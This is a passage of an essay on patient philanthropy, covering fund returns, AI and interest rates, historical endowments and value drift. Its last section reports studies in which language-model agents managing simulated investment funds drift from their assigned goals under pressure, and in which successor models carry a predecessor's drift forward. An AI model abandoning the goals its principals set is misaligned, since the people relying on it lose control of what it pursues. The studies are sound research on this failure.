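A reasonable high case combines the world's return since 1900 with the slowest cost growth, which gives an R of 2.6%, as in the earlier model of cash gifts. The low case combines the return since 2000 with the fastest cost growth, which gives an R of −3.1%, and after 50 years the fund can do less than a quarter of the good it could do today. Bouchard's example, in which costs rose about 7.5% a year, is worse still.

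The extreme cases are probably less likely than the middle ones. Dimson and colleagues find that real returns on shares tend to be higher when the economy grows faster. Faster growth would usually raise poor people's incomes too, which makes doing good more expensive, so low returns would tend to come with slow cost growth. The link is loose, though, because a boom in rich countries may not reach the poorest people.

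For cash gifts, R is probably positive but small. For the best health programmes, it could well be negative for several decades unless researchers keep finding new ones. The fund also has to be in shares, because a bond fund earning 2.0% would have a negative R in every column. The 60:40 mixture, at 3.4%, would do slightly worse than the top row. None of these figures includes the risk of losing the fund.

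### What interest rates should show about AI

AI could move both r and g much further than this. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates to check whether investors expect that. In a 2023 forum post, they argued that if people expected AI to make them much richer, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real rates would rise. If people expected AI to kill everyone, saving would be pointless, and rates would have to rise to persuade anyone to lend. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) derives both effects from standard financial theory.

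In the simplest version of that theory, the safe real interest rate is roughly

ρ + θG + x,

where ρ is savers' impatience, G is the yearly growth they expect in their own consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses value for them, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. With θ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 11% a year adds 18 percentage points to the rate. If the faster growth starts only in ten years, average growth over the next 30 years is 8%, and the 30-year rate should still rise by 12 points. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds one point.

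In 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. By 2026, rates still had not risen to reflect transformative AI. In March, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In August, Klein's *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (2026) argued that real rates were too low even for an ordinary productivity boom like the one that began in the mid-1990s, when output per hour grew 3.6% a year for about eight years instead of 1.7%. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a debate among Federal Reserve policymakers about what AI means for rates.

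Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields unexpectedly fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus brought forward their expected date for general AI. In several statistical tests, the falls were larger than chance would explain.

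If the simple theory holds, investors took good news about AI as a sign that consumption would grow more slowly, by about 0.05 points a year with θ = 2, or that an extreme outcome was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that wealthy shareholders may save much of their gains in safe bonds, or that investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, but they cannot tell which explanation is right. The yield movements are about a hundred times smaller than the 12 points in the example above, so they show that bond investors pay attention to AI, but not that they expect explosive growth.

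The most serious challenge to the test comes from the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that safe rates can fall because good news about AI shifts wealth towards shareholders, and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer.

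A patient fund that holds shares could therefore earn a very high return while bond yields stay low. At 20% a year, it would grow about 2.5 times in five years, far below the 10 to 100 times that MacAskill and Davidson consider plausible. Their claim also depends on markets having missed something. Low bond yields don't show that markets have, because they fit equally well with AI mattering less than its developers hope.

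### When higher rates help a patient donor

Higher interest rates would not by themselves give a donor a reason to wait because, as in Trammell's argument about impatience, faster income growth raises her costs along with her return. In the simple theory, and leaving out extinction, her net return is

R = ρ + θ(G_S − G_P),

where G_S is growth in savers' consumption and G_P is growth in the consumption of the people she helps. Take ρ = 1% and θ = 2. If both groups grow 11% a year, R is 1%. If savers grow 11% a year and the poorest only 2.6%, R is about 18%. A rise in rates that comes from extinction risk doesn't help her either, since she runs the same risk of losing the chance to spend.

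The gain from waiting through an AI boom would therefore come mostly from poor people not sharing in it. That would also make the wait worse for people who are poor in the meantime, who may be very poor compared with those around them. With zero pure time preference, a donor would still wait if enough people remained poor afterwards for her larger fund to help. If governments or other donors shared out the gains first, G_P would rise sharply and she would lose much of her advantage.

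### Cheap machines and scarce people

Even this formula treats consumption as a single thing, which it may not be. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected to the interest-rate test because "economic growth" is not one thing. Trammell and Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, explained to Patel why this matters for returns.

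Suppose one robot can build a hundred robots in a year. Measured in robots, the interest rate is about 10,000%. But there are no more human ballerinas than before, so if people still value ballet as much as they do now, the price of a robot falls quickly relative to that of a performance. Someone who lent robots and spent the proceeds on ballet would gain far less than 10,000%. Trammell argues that the real interest rate therefore depends on what the investor plans to buy.

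If a charitable fund grows 30% in a year while the price of machine-made vaccines halves and the price of an hour of a human carer's time rises 25%, the fund can buy 2.6 times as many vaccines but only 4% more hours of care. A single inflation rate would hide this difference, and new products make any such rate harder to interpret. Trammell told Epoch AI, a research organisation where he now heads economics, that real GDP "is not a quantity". A donor can avoid much of the problem by working out R separately for each thing she might fund.

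Most programmes pay for both goods and human work. Saving a life might cost $5,000, half for nets and drugs and half for local health workers' time. If AI makes the goods almost free but wages double, the cost is still about $5,000. If machines can also do the health workers' jobs, and patients accept that, the cost could fall to almost nothing. How much of a programme's cost is human work may therefore matter more than the return on the fund.

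Imas expects people to keep paying extra for some human work. In an experiment he described, people would pay much more for a one-off art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When he told them there were 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. He takes this as a sign that buyers value a connection with the artist. This is only one experiment about art, and a parent whose child has malaria may care much less whether a person or an AI delivers the drugs.

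Trammell thinks spending on human work is more likely to stay a small part of the economy. He imagines a Mongolian in the distant past predicting that people with plenty of horses, yogurt and yurts would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy. If AI keeps producing new treatments that people want, the value of a large fund's extra spending will fall more slowly, and machine-made goods could get cheaper for a long time without the fund running out of good uses for its money.

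Future land and energy prices are harder to predict. Nobody can make more land, so richer people might bid up its price. But Patel argued that a house is valuable largely because it is near other people, and he expects that nearness to matter less to production when machines do most of the work. Energy is likely to stay expensive while power stations take years to build, and to become cheaper if machines can build them quickly. A donor who wants to fund housing or anything that uses a lot of electricity has no firm basis for assuming that prices will rise or fall.

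These price changes also affect r, because a fund earns the market return only if it owns the whole market. Patel noted that much of the recent growth has come from a few companies, some of them private and hard for ordinary investors to buy. Trammell replied that private companies make up well under 20% of the value of US companies, excluding tiny ones, and that he expects the largest AI developers to list their shares. Dimson and colleagues report that the US market is more concentrated than at any time in at least a century. But new technology hasn't always been the better investment. Railways shrank from 63% of the US market in 1900 to less than 1% today, yet railway shares beat the market as a whole.

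### Measurements that would settle the sign

Waiting for more data on shares won't make estimates of their average return much more precise. If yearly returns are independent and have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, it would take about 2,000 years of data to estimate one country's average return to within one percentage point either way with 95% confidence. A world index varies less, but even with a standard deviation of 17 points it would take more than 1,000 years.

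Cost growth is much easier to measure. GiveWell, or anyone with its records, could estimate what saving one more life would have cost in each past year, using today's methods and one definition of a life saved. Over 15 years, costs would rise about 47% if g were 2.6% and about 160% if it were 6.6%, so even rough estimates should distinguish the two. The estimates would have to track what the next dollar achieves rather than the average dollar, because the average wouldn't show when good programmes run out of room for more funding. Researchers would also need to record how many new programmes they found each year, and how good these were compared with cash transfers, to separate the effect of finding new programmes from that of using up existing ones.

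For AI, the most useful figure to follow is the gap between growth in shareholders' wealth and growth in the incomes of the people a donor wants to help, because the gap affects her net return more than either growth rate alone. Charities could also report how much of their costs goes on human work and how the price of that work changes. Imas complained to Patel that economists have almost no data on how much people would pay to keep a person involved in a given task. He suggested asking people to choose between versions of a service that differ only in whether a person or a machine does one part of it. Health charities could ask patients the same question about diagnosis, nursing and the delivery of drugs.

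## Whether long-lived funds survive

In the worked example at the start, waiting stopped being worthwhile once the chance of losing the fund passed about 1.9% a year. History gives some idea of how large that chance is, because a few people have tried to make money grow for a century or more, and records of religious endowments go back much further.

### Five attempts

Franklin told Boston and Philadelphia to lend his money to young craftsmen at interest, so that each fund would grow. Chris Carosa's *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017) reports that he expected each fund to reach £131,000 after a hundred years, which is what £1,000 becomes at 5% interest with no losses. Each city was then to spend £100,000 and leave the remaining £31,000 to grow for another century. When and Where in Boston's *Franklin Fund is established* gives his forecast for the end of the second century, on the same assumptions,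 as £4,061,000.

Franklin forecast that each fund would reach £4,061,000, about $18 million at the exchange rate of his day. In 1990 Boston's fund held $5 million, a little over a quarter of that, and Philadelphia's held $2.3 million, about an eighth. Some borrowers never repaid, and few young craftsmen qualified for loans once apprenticeships became rare. Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site, attributes Boston's lead to different management. If growth alone explains the gap, Boston's fund grew only about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than Philadelphia's.

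The managers also moved away from Franklin's instructions. Mental Floss reports that Boston's fund lent to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990. Both funds ended on schedule, and the states received about three quarters of the money. That left the city of Philadelphia with about $520,000, according to *Benjamin Franklin’s ‘Penny Saved’ Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, April 1990).

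Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 to be invested until all the sons and grandsons alive at his death had died, when his descendants would inherit it. His family sued and lost. Some people feared such a fund could come to own a dangerous share of the country, and in 1800 Parliament passed the Accumulations Act, which in most cases stopped later wills from reinvesting income for more than 21 years after a death. The last of the grandsons died in 1856. At 5% a year the fund would have passed £10 million by then, but legal costs and poor management had used up most of the growth, and the heirs divided little more than Thellusson had left.

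English law dropped this limit for most new private trusts in 2010 but kept a 21-year limit for charitable ones. The limit applies to income, so a charity can still hold shares for longer and gain if their price rises.

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, put nearly $3 million into trusts in the middle of the twentieth century. Some were to accumulate for 500 years and others for 1,000, after which the money would go to the state of Pennsylvania, which he hoped could then abolish taxes. In the meantime, the Unitarian church would receive a small part of the income. At 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $39 quadrillion in 500 years, many times the world's wealth today. In the 1970s Pennsylvania's courts ruled that accumulation on this scale was unreasonable and ordered the trustees to pay the income to the Unitarians. The capital survived, but it could no longer grow by reinvestment.

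Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber magnate, died in 1919. His will held back most of his estate until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild born in his lifetime, close to the longest delay that the traditional rule against perpetuities allowed. Twelve descendants finally received the money in 2011. The essayist Gwern Branwen estimates that the estate was worth about $400 million in modern money at Burt's death and about $100 million at payout. He found no scandal or confiscation, only small payments and minor defeats in court. If the starting figure is right, the estate lost about 1.5% a year after inflation. At 5.2% a year, the long-run return on global shares, it would have grown to about $42 billion.

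The UK's National Fund began in 1928 with an anonymous gift of £500,000, which was meant to grow until it could help pay off the whole national debt. Its investments did well, and by 2022 the fund had grown about 1,200-fold before inflation, to about £600 million. But government borrowing had pushed the debt past £2 trillion, so the fund could have repaid less than 0.03% of it. That year the High Court ruled that the original aim was out of reach and that the money should go towards reducing the debt.

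These five funds are a poor sample, because people remember funds that were unusually large or strange, and a fund that failed in its first decade would rarely have left a record. Still, no government confiscated any of them. Courts stopped two from accumulating, and two others lost most of their growth to poor investment or legal costs.

Ordinary endowments have similar trouble with investment. *The Risk, Reward, and Asset Allocation of Nonprofit Endowment Funds* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes a study of tax filings from about 40,000 American endowments between 2008 and 2020. Many earned less than a simple index of shares and bonds, and results were closely linked to the quality of oversight. According to NBER's *Investment Returns of Nonprofit Endowments*, the median endowment grew 3.4% a year over that period, though growth depends on payouts and new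 gifts as well as investment returns.

### Monasteries and waqfs

Governments have often taken endowments that belonged to religious bodies. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII's government closed about 800 monasteries in England and Wales and took their land. In 1789 France's National Assembly put Church property at the nation's disposal.

A waqf is an Islamic endowment. Its founder permanently gives up a property, usually land or buildings, and the income supports a mosque, a school, a fountain or sometimes the founder's own family. Muslims founded many thousands of them. In 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II began to put the revenues of the large waqfs under a state ministry, and in 1952 Egypt's new government abolished family waqfs.

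Branwen thinks this record is strong evidence against trusts meant to last for centuries. He blames courts that refuse to enforce the wishes of the dead, upheavals that destroy property rights, and economic change that makes old institutions obsolete. He thinks a better legal structure would not help, since founders have been trying for millennia. A few institutions, such as Oxford and Cambridge, have survived, which he attributes to England's unusually stable property rights.

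Trammell gave three replies in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*. The first, as Branwen summarises it, is that many of the failed philanthropies may never have been meant to be permanent. Branwen answers that founders plainly wanted them to last. Donors paid for a mass to be said every year until the Second Coming, and Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf.

Trammell's point is stronger if it is about growth rather than permanence. A monastery could aim to last forever and still spend its income every year on monks, buildings and alms. Such endowments show how often institutions lose their property, but they are much weaker evidence of what a fund that reinvested its income would have been worth if it had survived.

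His second reply is that counting closed waqfs can understate the chance of survival, because one event can close many of them. Suppose a conquest that seizes every waqf in a region has a 0.5% chance of happening each year. Each waqf then has about a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If the region has a billion waqfs, a single conquest will probably close them all within that time, and an observer who counts each closure separately will conclude that the chance of survival is below one in a billion.

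Branwen thinks the correlation between waqfs hardly matters, because they had separate managers, tasks and endowments, and correlation only widens the margin of error around the observed rate. But in Trammell's example the margin is so wide that the number of waqfs is almost useless as evidence, and the number of separate waves of confiscation matters instead. There have been a fair number of these waves, in countries with very different laws. England has had one great wave in the roughly 960 years since the Norman Conquest, which suggests a rate near 0.1% a year for a well-chosen country, and most places have been less stable. The evidence therefore doesn't justify confidence that a fund will last a thousand years, but a fund could still have a useful chance of surviving for one or two centuries.

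The third disagreement is about whether a fund's risk rises with its wealth. A fund that grows faster than the economy becomes a more tempting target, and if its risk rises with its wealth, the growth that justifies waiting also makes loss more likely. Trammell doubted that risk rises this way. He contrasted pogroms with the seizure of Church property, apparently to show that people without great wealth lose their belongings too. Branwen objects that the poor have almost nothing to take. The history of the five funds gives Branwen some support. Parliament passed an Act in response to Thellusson's £600,000 because of what it might grow into, and the size of Holdeen's projected fortune counted against him in court.

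### Estimates of the yearly loss

Founders Pledge's 2020 report found that persistence, the chance that the money still goes to good uses, had less effect on its results than returns or learning. It argued that a fund could avoid most of the danger if it were legally required to give to charity and legally separate from Founders Pledge. But its model covers only ten years. Over ten years, a 2% yearly risk reduces a fund's expected value by 18%, while a 5% return adds 63%. Over 200 years, the same risk leaves the fund less than a 2% chance of surviving.

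Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that his "very tentative" estimate of the rate at which long-lived institutions fail was half a percent a year, counting both loss of the money and drift in its purpose. He based it on what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years or so that explicitly aimed to last and had fairly well-defined values. The researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that nations cease to exist at about the same rate, which is some reassurance, though a fund can outlive its country.

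Stock market history gives a lower rate. In two of the 23 countries that Dimson and colleagues followed from 1900 to 2018, Russia and China, shareholders lost everything. That is two events in about 2,700 country-years, or about 0.07% a year. This rate leaves out seizures aimed at particular owners, because those do not show up in market returns.

Extinction and similar disasters would end any fund. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, which is about 0.18% a year. At the other extreme, about 4% of American nonprofits close each year. That rate overstates the risk to a fund with its own money, because many nonprofits close when donations stop.

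These rates are easier to compare as half-lives. A fund's half-life is the time after which it has an even chance of still existing. If its chance of ceasing to exist is a constant p each year, its half-life is ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) years.

| Source of the rate | Yearly loss | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National confiscation of shares, 1900–2018 | 0.07% | about 1,000 years | 93% | 87% |
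| Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe | 0.18% | 380 years | 83% | 69% |
| Trammell's look at lasting institutions | 0.5% | 138 years | 61% | 37% |
| The worked example | 2% | 34 years | 13% | 1.8% |
| Closure of American nonprofits | 4% | 17 years | 1.7% | 0.03% |

Trammell's figure comes closest of the five to describing a patient fund, but it rests on the least work. He chose institutions that aimed to last, and those that vanished early are the hardest to find a thousand years later, which would make the rate look too low. The true rate for a new fund could be two or three times as high. At 1.5% a year, the half-life is 46 years.

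### Which losses the market repays

A donor shouldn't subtract every kind of loss from her return, because share prices already reflect some risks. Suppose investors want an average return of 5% and think there is a 1% chance each year that the government will seize everybody's shares. They will pay less for the shares, so that the return in a year without a seizure is about 6.1%. A patient fund that holds the same shares gets the same return in those years, and its average, including the risk of seizure, is still 5%.

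If instead the 1% risk applies only to her fund, because a court may object to its size or a government may want its land, other investors have no reason to care, so share prices stay the same. She still earns 5% in a safe year, but her average return falls to about 3.95%. Over a century, an investment at 5% grows 131-fold on average, while hers grows 48-fold.

For the same reason, a donor who starts from a world index that counts the markets lost in Russia and China has already allowed for national confiscation, and would count it twice by also including it in δ. But if she starts from the long record of American shares, she has not allowed for it, because the United States had no such loss.

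This form of repayment is not guaranteed. Shareholders in Russia before 1917 may not have seen the revolution coming, and investors don't demand higher returns for a risk they overlook. There is some evidence that people respond to the risk. *Discounting and Expropriation Risk* used two surveys, one of people over 50 in eleven European countries, and found that people who face more risk of losing property to the government or to criminals discount the future more. If they save less as a result, borrowers have to offer higher returns. The surveys do not show whether returns rise enough to cover the loss.

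Most of the historical danger to endowments seems to be the kind that higher market returns don't compensate for, because it fell on particular funds rather than on investors in general. Henry VIII took the monasteries' land but left most other landowners alone, the Pennsylvania judges ruled only on Holdeen's trusts, and a law that sets a minimum payout for foundations doesn't affect private investors. If national confiscation accounts for only about 0.07 percentage points of Trammell's 0.5%, a donor who allows for compensation through higher returns should still subtract more than 0.4% a year from the fund's expected return.

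### Why the average depends on the survivors

Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) invited readers to imagine multiplying their giving by 750,000. A 7% annual return produces that multiple over 200 years, assuming no losses and ignoring rising costs. With the 0.5% annual loss rate, the average multiple would fall to about 276,000, and 63% of such funds would leave nothing. Franklin's gift to Boston grew roughly 1,100-fold over 200 years, before adjusting for inflation, though its managers spent part of it halfway through.

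An example with less generous numbers shows how much the average depends on the few funds that survive. Suppose a $1 million fund earns 5% a year, the cost of doing good rises 2.6% a year (the rate for cash gifts at η = 1), and the fund has a 2% chance of being lost each year. If it lasts 200 years, it does 102 times as much good as the $1 million would do today. Its chance of lasting that long is 1.8%, so on average it does about 1.8 times as much good. A donor who maximises expected good should therefore wait, even though there is a more than 98% chance that she would have done better to spend the money at once.

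This is why Trammell can accept that nearly all such funds fail and still favour them, but it also limits his argument. A 99% chance of failure per century is about 4.5% a year, and a fund that earns 5% at that risk grows by only 0.3% a year on average. If costs grow faster than that, waiting is a mistake, however large the few surviving funds become.

Uncertainty about the loss rate helps the patient donor. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4%. A fund then has an 18% chance of lasting 200 years, because in half the cases the rate is low and the fund has a 37% chance. At the average rate of 2.25%, its chance would be only about 1%. Almost all the expected value comes from the case where the rate is low. So a donor who is half persuaded by Branwen may still have reason to wait, and further evidence on the rate would be very useful to her.

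The size of the fund matters too. A $1 million fund that survives does as much good as $102 million would today, an amount existing health programmes could spend well. A $1 billion fund that survives would need good uses for the equivalent of $102 billion, and as the best ones became fully funded, an average of 1.8 could easily fall below 1.

A large donor therefore has more reason to split her money. If she sets up ten funds in different countries, each with an independent 2% risk of failing each year, the chance that at least one lasts 200 years rises from 1.8% to 16%. The expected sum is the same, but her money is less likely to end up as either nothing or more than can be used well. The gain disappears if one war, or one change in the law that other governments copy, would end all ten.

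## Whether holders keep their purposes

A fund can last for centuries and still fail its founder if the people who run it come to want something else. Value drift is a change in a holder's purposes that the founder would reject on reflection. If she would accept the change, it counts as learning, which is one of the benefits of waiting.

If a donor leaves money for bed nets and her trustees buy a malaria vaccine forty years later because it saves more lives per dollar, the change is learning, whereas giving the money to an opera house because they enjoy opera would be drift. Better programmes already appear in the model as slower cost growth, so a donor who has allowed for them there should not count them again.

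Changes in moral views are harder to classify. Trustees in 2080 might decide that farmed animals matter more than malaria, and they could not ask the donor. Wiblin and colleagues cite the Rhodes Scholarships as a case where loyalty to the original terms would have been a mistake. Cecil Rhodes's will excluded women, and the trust admitted them only in the 1970s, after Parliament had made the change possible. Few people now see this as a betrayal, but nobody can know whether Rhodes would have accepted it. Trustees who want a change will tend to assume that the founder would have agreed.

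A foundation's purposes can drift even when its board members act in good faith. Many boards choose their own successors, so small differences between one board and the next add up. If the board changes every ten years, and each new board keeps 95% of the previous one's priorities, about 60% of the original priorities remain after a century.

Staff also have their own interests, which Galle thinks partly explain how foundations behave once no donor oversees them. In a patient fund, the managers' jobs last only as long as the money does, so they have a reason never to spend it. A manager who says every year that the right moment hasn't come may be following the founder's plan or protecting her salary, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

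Courts can also redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one has become impossible or impracticable, under a doctrine called cy pres. The High Court did this with the National Fund.

### Ford and Buck

Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000, to serve scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare. He and his father left it most of the company's shares, which made it the largest foundation in the country. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, led it as it grew from a local charity into a national one. He resigned as a trustee in 1976, complaining in his letter that the foundation was a creature of capitalism but that its work showed little recognition of this.

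The Ford Foundation is weak evidence of drift, though critics often cite it. The founders wrote down almost no purpose beyond the public welfare, and much of their motive was to keep the company in the family despite estate taxes. The complaint came from a grandson who had helped run the foundation while it changed. Still, the case illustrates how much trustees can change a foundation whose purpose is this broad.

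Beryl Buck, a widow who died in 1975, left her estate to the San Francisco Foundation to help the needy and support other charitable purposes in Marin County, just north of the city. Her oil shares were worth roughly $10 million. In 1979 Shell bought the oil company, and the gift became worth about $260 million.

Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, and in 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck would have wanted this if she had known how large her gift would become. In 1986 the foundation gave up and resigned as trustee. The judge kept the original terms, ruling that cy pres does not apply merely because money could do more good elsewhere. A new foundation in Marin took over the fund.

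This outcome matters for patient funds because they aim for the same kind of growth. Marin could easily use $10 million, but 26 times as much was a poor fit. A founder who writes a purpose to suit $1 million and hopes the fund will grow a hundredfold should expect a similar problem.

### Donors who stop giving

The only figures on value drift in patient donors' own circle are for individuals in effective altruism. Joey (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, followed up 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. Of the 16 who had been giving about half their income or making an equivalent commitment, nine were still doing so five years later. Of the 22 who had been contributing at about the level of a tenth, eight were still doing so.

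Todd (2020), in *more empirical data on value drift*, compared these results with five other estimates. He ran 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with a large social impact. The table converts some of the figures to yearly rates.

| Group | People | Share who left or cut back | Period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors at about half their income | 16 | 44% cut back or left | 5 years | 11% |
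| Donors at about a tenth | 22 | 64% cut back or left | 5 years | 18% |
| Early team of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 18% left | 9 years | 2% |
| Guests at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 14% left | 6 years | 3% |
| Speakers at the same retreat | 24 | 4% left | 6 years | 0.7% |
| People who took a 2014 survey of the movement | about 1,500 | 40% missing | 4 years | 12% |

The rates vary so much partly because they measure different things. Most of the seven people who stopped giving half their income dropped to about a tenth, and Todd estimates that only two left altogether. The survey estimate compares the number of people who answered in 2014 with the number who said in 2018 that they had joined by 2014, so a committed member who skipped the second survey counts as gone.

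The samples are also small, and friends or colleagues usually judged who had left. Both authors wrote before the movement's first major scandal, the 2022 collapse of FTX, a crypto exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors. Todd had warned that such an event could make more people leave.

More importantly, none of these figures separates drift from learning. Todd chose not to judge people's reasons for leaving, so someone who decided after careful thought that the movement was wrong counts the same as someone who lost interest. Joey did not count a change of cause as drift, though a donor might consider it serious drift. A commenter on Joey's post added that people who move to a city where they know no other members may keep their values and lose only their motivation.

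Todd estimates that 10% of the most committed and socially connected members will reduce their involvement over five years, rising to 40% of people who have pledged to give but are otherwise not very involved. These figures are equivalent to about 2.1% and 9.7% a year. He expects the rate to fall with time, and in one illustration a highly engaged person has about a 70% chance of staying for a whole career.

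If a donor who loses interest gives nothing, even Todd's lowest estimate of the yearly loss is slightly above the 1.9% at which the donor in the worked example breaks even. A person who plans to invest in her own name and give decades later therefore needs some safeguard against losing interest, or a much higher return.

### Drift in the model

Drifted money is rarely worth nothing to the founder. Let d be the share of a fund that drifts each year, and v the good that a drifted dollar does, by the founder's standards, compared with a dollar that still serves her purposes. The yearly loss is then

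d × (1 − v).

If 1% of the fund drifts each year and drifted money is worth half as much (v = 0.5), the loss is 0.5% a year. A donor adds this loss to her discount rate, δ, which lowers the highest acceptable chance of total loss in the worked example to about 1.4% a year. If the new managers worked against her aims, so that each drifted dollar undid half a dollar's worth of good, v would be −0.5 and the loss would be 1.5% a year.

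The 0.5% rate stays constant only if drifted money keeps drifting and halves in value each time. If each dollar drifts once and then stays at half its value, the rate falls over time. After 100 years, 37% of the fund still serves the original purposes, and the whole fund does 68% as much good as it would without drift, compared with 61% under a steady 0.5% annual loss. After 200 years, the fund does 57% as much good as it would without drift, compared with 37% under the steady loss.

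Trammell's estimate that long-lived institutions fail at a rate of half a percent a year already includes drift, so a donor who uses it should not add drift again. In this example, drift alone accounts for the entire half percent, leaving nothing for war, confiscation or bad investments. So either drift is slower or milder than in the example, or his estimate is too low.

### What it costs to bind a fund

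The simplest protection is an irrevocable transfer. Joey recommends a donor-advised fund for people who don't yet know where to give, because they can't later spend the money on a fancier wedding or a bigger house. But they also can't take the money back if the fund's managers do badly, or if the best use turns out to be something a charity can't legally pay for.

Todd's figures suggest when an irrevocable transfer is worth making. His illustration has a 10% chance of leaving in the first five years and 7% in the next five, or about 16% over ten years. If a donor's money would otherwise lose all its value when she left, the transfer is worthwhile only if the lost flexibility reduces that value by less than 16%. At his 40% estimate, the chance of leaving within ten years is more than half, so she should accept much greater restrictions.

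A written constitution protects the purpose after the donor has gone, but it has to be narrow enough for a court to enforce and broad enough to survive change. Buck's terms were enforceable, but they kept the money in Marin, a rich county. If a dollar did three times as much good in the poorer counties nearby, keeping the whole fund in Marin gave up two thirds of what it could have achieved. Ford's terms were broad enough to allow almost anything. A founder can write down her reasons as well as her purpose, and let trustees change the purpose only if two successive boards agree, five years apart. This rule would stop some drift, but it would also delay learning and could leave the fund unable to react to a crisis.

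Outside trustees can block changes that suit the staff. They need enough independence to disagree with the managers and enough knowledge to tell whether a change departs from the original purpose or reflects something learned, and people with both are hard to find. They may also have goals of their own, and someone has to choose their successors.

A fixed end date limits how far the fund can drift. If 1% of the undrifted money drifts each year and drifted money is worth half as much, a fund that closes after 25 years loses about 11% of its value to drift, compared with 32% after a century. But at the net return of 2.6% a year for cash gifts, the fund's power to do good grows 1.9-fold in 25 years and 13-fold in a century, or about 1.7-fold and 8.9-fold after drift. An end date chosen only to prevent drift is therefore not worthwhile unless drift removes more value each year than the fund gains.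 It can also force managers to spend during a market crash or just before a much better opportunity.

### Whether AI could hold a purpose exactly

All of these protections rely on people, who age, die and choose successors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove this source of drift. They discuss artificial general intelligence and institutions that might last for millions of years, but their argument applies equally to a fund.

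A human founder can leave only a text, which later readers interpret in their own way. An AI system is digital, so its owners can store many exact copies of the whole system, including whatever makes it pursue a goal. They can keep these in different places and compare them. If each copy has a 1% chance each year of an error at a given binary digit, and errors are independent, the majority of nine copies will be wrong about that digit roughly once in 80 million years. A few more copies make errors negligible even in very large files.

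An AI that keeps learning could still change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose keeping the original system as a check. If a later version proposes something unexpected, its owners can restart the original, explain the situation and ask whether it agrees, which a human foundation cannot do with its founder two hundred years later.

The argument assumes that developers can give an AI the intended goal, since exact copying preserves a badly specified goal as well as a good one. It also assumes that no outside power intervenes. For now, a person or a company has to own whatever an AI manages, so a court can alter the terms, and the human owners' purposes can change even if the AI's don't.

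### Goal drift in language-model agents

Current AI agents are far from the systems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as managers of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's instructions set a goal, such as keeping its portfolio companies' emissions low. The agent then received emails and news stories that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch.

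The drift score measures how much these pressures reduce the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Each test was run 20 times with different random details. With a brief statement of the goal, average scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Explicitly telling the agents to ignore everything else reduced the scores considerably.

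Another test resembles a patient fund more closely. The agents had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that it had and return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly, even after 64 simulated quarters of making money, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents were worse at selling the old profitable shares than at choosing new ones. A patient fund's manager would make the same mistake by continuing to hold investments when it was time to spend.

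The agents seem to have been copying their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making period with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less, so the length of the record alone did not explain the result. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. If they are right, a manager that has invested for 50 years could find it harder to start spending, because its record contains 200 quarters in which it did not spend.

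Newer models did better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 quarters in any model except GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several carried on in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in all the fund-management tests, though most of the newer models recovered in a simulated emergency room.

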